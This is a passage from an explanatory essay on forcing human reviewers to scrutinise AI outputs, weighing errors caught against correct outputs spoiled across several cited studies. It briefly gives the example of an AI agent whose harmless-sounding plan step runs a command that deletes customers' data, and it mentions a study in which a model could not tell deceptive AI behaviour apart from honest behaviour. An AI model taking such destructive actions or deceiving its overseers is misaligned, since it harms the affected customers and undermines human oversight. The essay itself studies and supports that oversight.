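Even so, the rule favours adding friction to the review of plans. An unnecessary rejection does little harm at that stage, since the AI hasn't changed anything yet and can write another plan in seconds. But reviewing the plan can't replace checking the commands. For example, a plan may include a sensible step such as "Remove the old test data", and the command that carries it out might still delete the customers' data.

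The eye doctors interviewed by Bach and colleagues proposed a different criterion, the complexity of the case. They expected forced steps to help more in complex cases, where they already wanted to double-check their intuition. Complex cases probably do contain more errors, but a reviewer's objections are also most likely to be mistaken in those cases.

### Choosing by uncertainty or disagreement

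Forcing also helps more where the AI is more likely to be wrong. Suppose software flagged 100 of the 1,000 cases in the opening example as doubtful, and those 100 included 25 of the AI's 50 errors.

| Cases with a forced step | Extra errors caught | Extra correct outputs spoiled | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 15 | 28.5 | −13.5 |
| The 100 flagged cases, 25 of them wrong | 7.5 | 2.25 | +5.25 |
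| 100 cases at random, 5 of them wrong | 1.5 | 2.85 | −1.35 |

Forcing review only on flagged items raises accuracy instead of lowering it, and takes a tenth of the time. But this works only if the flags pick out errors, and the AI's own confidence may be a poor guide to where the errors are.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* tested this with GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, on questions ranging from science to spotting deceptive AI behaviour. The AI alone got 68.9% right, and the majority answer from several people got 49.9%. Software that chose between the two answers according to their confidence got 69.3%. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of questions, so choosing perfectly between them would have given about 78%. The software couldn't identify those questions because the AI was often as confident when wrong as when right. On the deception tasks, the AI's confidence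 was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

On the questions where the AI was least confident, it got 37.7% right and unaided people got 28.4%. Sending doubtful cases to people can therefore give them the cases they are worst at. The participants were members of the public, and experts might have done better. The study was also far too small to establish a gain of 0.4 points.

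Disagreement between two AI systems could also flag work for forced review. This doesn't require either system to estimate its own reliability, but it misses errors that both make. In the earlier figures for models from different families, each model accepts 20% of false claims and both accept 8.2%. The second model therefore disputes about 59% of the false claims that the first accepts, and the other 41% go unflagged. The second model will also dispute some correct claims, and each of those adds a forced review in which the reviewer could change a correct answer to a wrong one.

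An organisation can also have a second person check the overrides. In the opening example, forced review produced 63 overrides, of which 25 were right and 38 wrong. Suppose a colleague examines only those 63, judges each correctly 80% of the time, and decides which ones stand. Twenty of the right overrides and about eight of the wrong ones would stand, leaving 962 cases correct, compared with 950.5 under ordinary review and 950 with no review. The second check adds 63 examinations. This estimate assumes that the colleague's mistakes are independent of the reviewer's, which is optimistic.

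### Letting software learn when to help

Software can learn from records of past decisions which kind of help works best in which situation, instead of relying on one criterion. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tried this on a task in which people chose the better of two exercise programmes for a fictional person. In reinforcement learning, software learns which actions earn the highest reward. "Offline" means that it learns from existing data, without experimenting on new users.

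The researchers first gave 142 people varying kinds of help:

- no help
- an explanation without a recommendation
- a recommendation with an explanation
- a recommendation that appeared only on request

They described each decision by five facts, including the person's need for cognition, their record so far, and whether the AI was right, which gave 64 possible situations. For each situation, the software estimated how often people had answered correctly with each kind of help, then chose the kind with the highest rate.

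New participants then used this policy in two experiments, with 316 and 964 people. They were more accurate than people who always saw a recommendation with an explanation. In the second experiment, they were also more accurate than people who always saw only an explanation and people who saw a random mix of all four. Some groups outperformed the AI. In the first experiment, people with high need for cognition scored 75% with the policy, compared with 71% for the AI and 59% for people alone.

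The policy achieved this largely by withholding the AI's help when the AI was wrong. It could do so because the researchers had given it information about when the AI was wrong, a simplification they acknowledge is unrealistic. Software that had this information in real use could discard the wrong answer. The experiments therefore show how much well-timed help could achieve, but not that software can time it well using only the information available in real use.

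Another finding from Buçinca and colleagues complicates the case for forced thinking. People with low need for cognition learned more about exercise when they saw only explanations, which suggests they were thinking harder, but they also followed the AI's mistakes more often. The wrong advice came with true but irrelevant facts, and thinking about those facts may have made the advice more convincing.

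When help was available on request, people with low need for cognition asked for it only 21% of the time, compared with 52% for the others. In the experiment with questions about films, people asked for advice almost every time. How well making people request help limits the AI's influence seems to depend on both the person and the task.

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) adapted the help participants received to their current trust in the AI. Participants answered each question alone, saw the AI's answer, made a final decision, learned the right answer, and rated their trust from 0 to 10. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, but 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. The same forcing function could therefore help doctors when their trust is high but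 harm them when it is low.

In one experiment, making people wait ten seconds before deciding on an answer to a science question reduced overreliance on the AI. They had to wait only when they had rated their trust above 8. The researchers did not test a pause on every question, so we don't know whether pausing only at high trust worked better. Short explanations of why the AI might be wrong did help more when people saw them only at moments of high trust than when they saw them every time. The main obstacle is measuring trust. The software had to ask people to rate their trust after every question, and Srinivasan and Thomason could not infer it reliably from behaviour alone.

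### Under time pressure

A forced step also has a different effect when people are in a hurry. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) gave people 20 minutes of logic puzzles about choosing medicines for sick aliens. Only some of them saw countdown timers. Choosing the second-best medicine counted as half right.

| | Accuracy | Time per puzzle | Followed wrong or second-best advice |
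|---|---|---|---|
| *No timer:* AI's answer first | 77% | 76 seconds | 41% |
| *No timer:* own answer first | 79% | 79 seconds | 36% |
| *Timer:* AI's answer first | 74% | 41 seconds | 59% |
| *Timer:* own answer first | 76% | 55 seconds | 44% |

With the timer, answering first significantly reduced overreliance but took 14 seconds longer per puzzle, and accuracy did not differ significantly. At these speeds, someone who sees the AI's answer first finishes about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes and earns about 22 points, while someone who answers first finishes 22 puzzles and earns about 17. The faster worker also loses more points to mistakes, about eight compared with five. Answering first is therefore better if a wrong answer does more harm than an unfinished case, but worse if waiting is as dangerous for a patient as getting the wrong drug.

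Swaroop and colleagues then looked for people who would benefit from being slowed down. On hard puzzles under time pressure, the half of participants who relied most on the AI scored 55% when they saw its answer first and 70% when they answered first. The other half were about equally accurate either way, and faster when they saw the AI's answer first. People's overreliance in the first half of the session also predicted their overreliance in the second, so software could in principle identify people who overrely as they work. This analysis was exploratory and the groups were small, so the findings need to be tested in a new experiment designed for that purpose.

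In some emergencies, delaying the AI's recommendation can serve the same purpose as a forced step. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, gave 35 clinicians a limited time to decide whether injured children in written scenarios needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. One display summarised each patient's data as it came in and gave a recommendation only at the end, when many participants had already decided. With this display, participants made more correct decisions than with no AI support and took no longer. The summary without a recommendation did not significantly help.

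Mastrianni and colleagues also describe two earlier experiments on the effect of giving people more time. In one, people who had first seen a wrong AI prediction moved further from it when they had more time. In the other, people who had answered before seeing the AI's advice became more willing to accept it. These results seem to conflict, but both make sense if hurried people tend to stay with whichever answer came first. If so, answer-first review may protect a hurried reviewer from the AI's errors, but it will also make them slower to correct their own.

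### Reasons to review besides accuracy

Someone could accept all these calculations and still want a person to review every case, because review has purposes besides accuracy. Somebody has to be answerable for a decision, the people it affects need a way to challenge it, and a reviewer might prevent a rare disaster that would barely change average accuracy. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), a study of people scoring sleep recordings, experts with AI typically did no better than the AI alone at marking individual events. The paper still recommends keeping the experts, partly for accountability and because people cope better with unusual cases.

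Accountability justifies having a responsible person, but it is a weak reason to make that person reconsider every item. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes human oversight as the safeguard on which every legal regime relies, and sets conditions for it to be real. Overseers must know that they may override the system, have practised on cases where it is wrong, and not be penalised in their careers for slowing work down. A forced question meets none of these conditions. A reviewer with a quota can answer it and approve the item anyway, and the organisation can then blame someone who never had a real chance to object.

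When people can challenge decisions, reviewers can concentrate on the contested cases. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, lets people ask for human intervention in certain fully automated decisions and contest the result. Someone who contests a refused loan often has information the system lacked, such as that a debt on file belongs to another person with the same name. Contested cases are therefore likely to contain more errors than average, so the break-even rule favours reviewing them thoroughly. However, many people never appeal, and nobody complains about a mistake in their favour, so appeals can't be the only check.

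The best reason to accept lower average accuracy is to catch rare, disastrous errors. Suppose one of the 50 errors in the opening example would do as much damage as 1,000 false overrides. If forcing raised the chance of catching it from 20% to 50%, the expected benefit would equal avoiding 300 false overrides, far more than the net loss of 13.5. Even a rise of about 1.4 percentage points would offset the loss, ignoring the reviewer's time.

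But it is hard to know whether forcing achieves even that. People are worse at finding things that rarely appear, and in the heart-sound trial, answering first did not help when the AI had failed completely. Showing that a catch rate had risen from 20% to 21.4% would take about 13,000 planted errors with the forced step and another 13,000 without it. An organisation that worries about disasters will usually have to decide without such evidence. It can still limit the harm if that decision is wrong by forcing review only for actions that could cause a disaster, such as deleting a live database.
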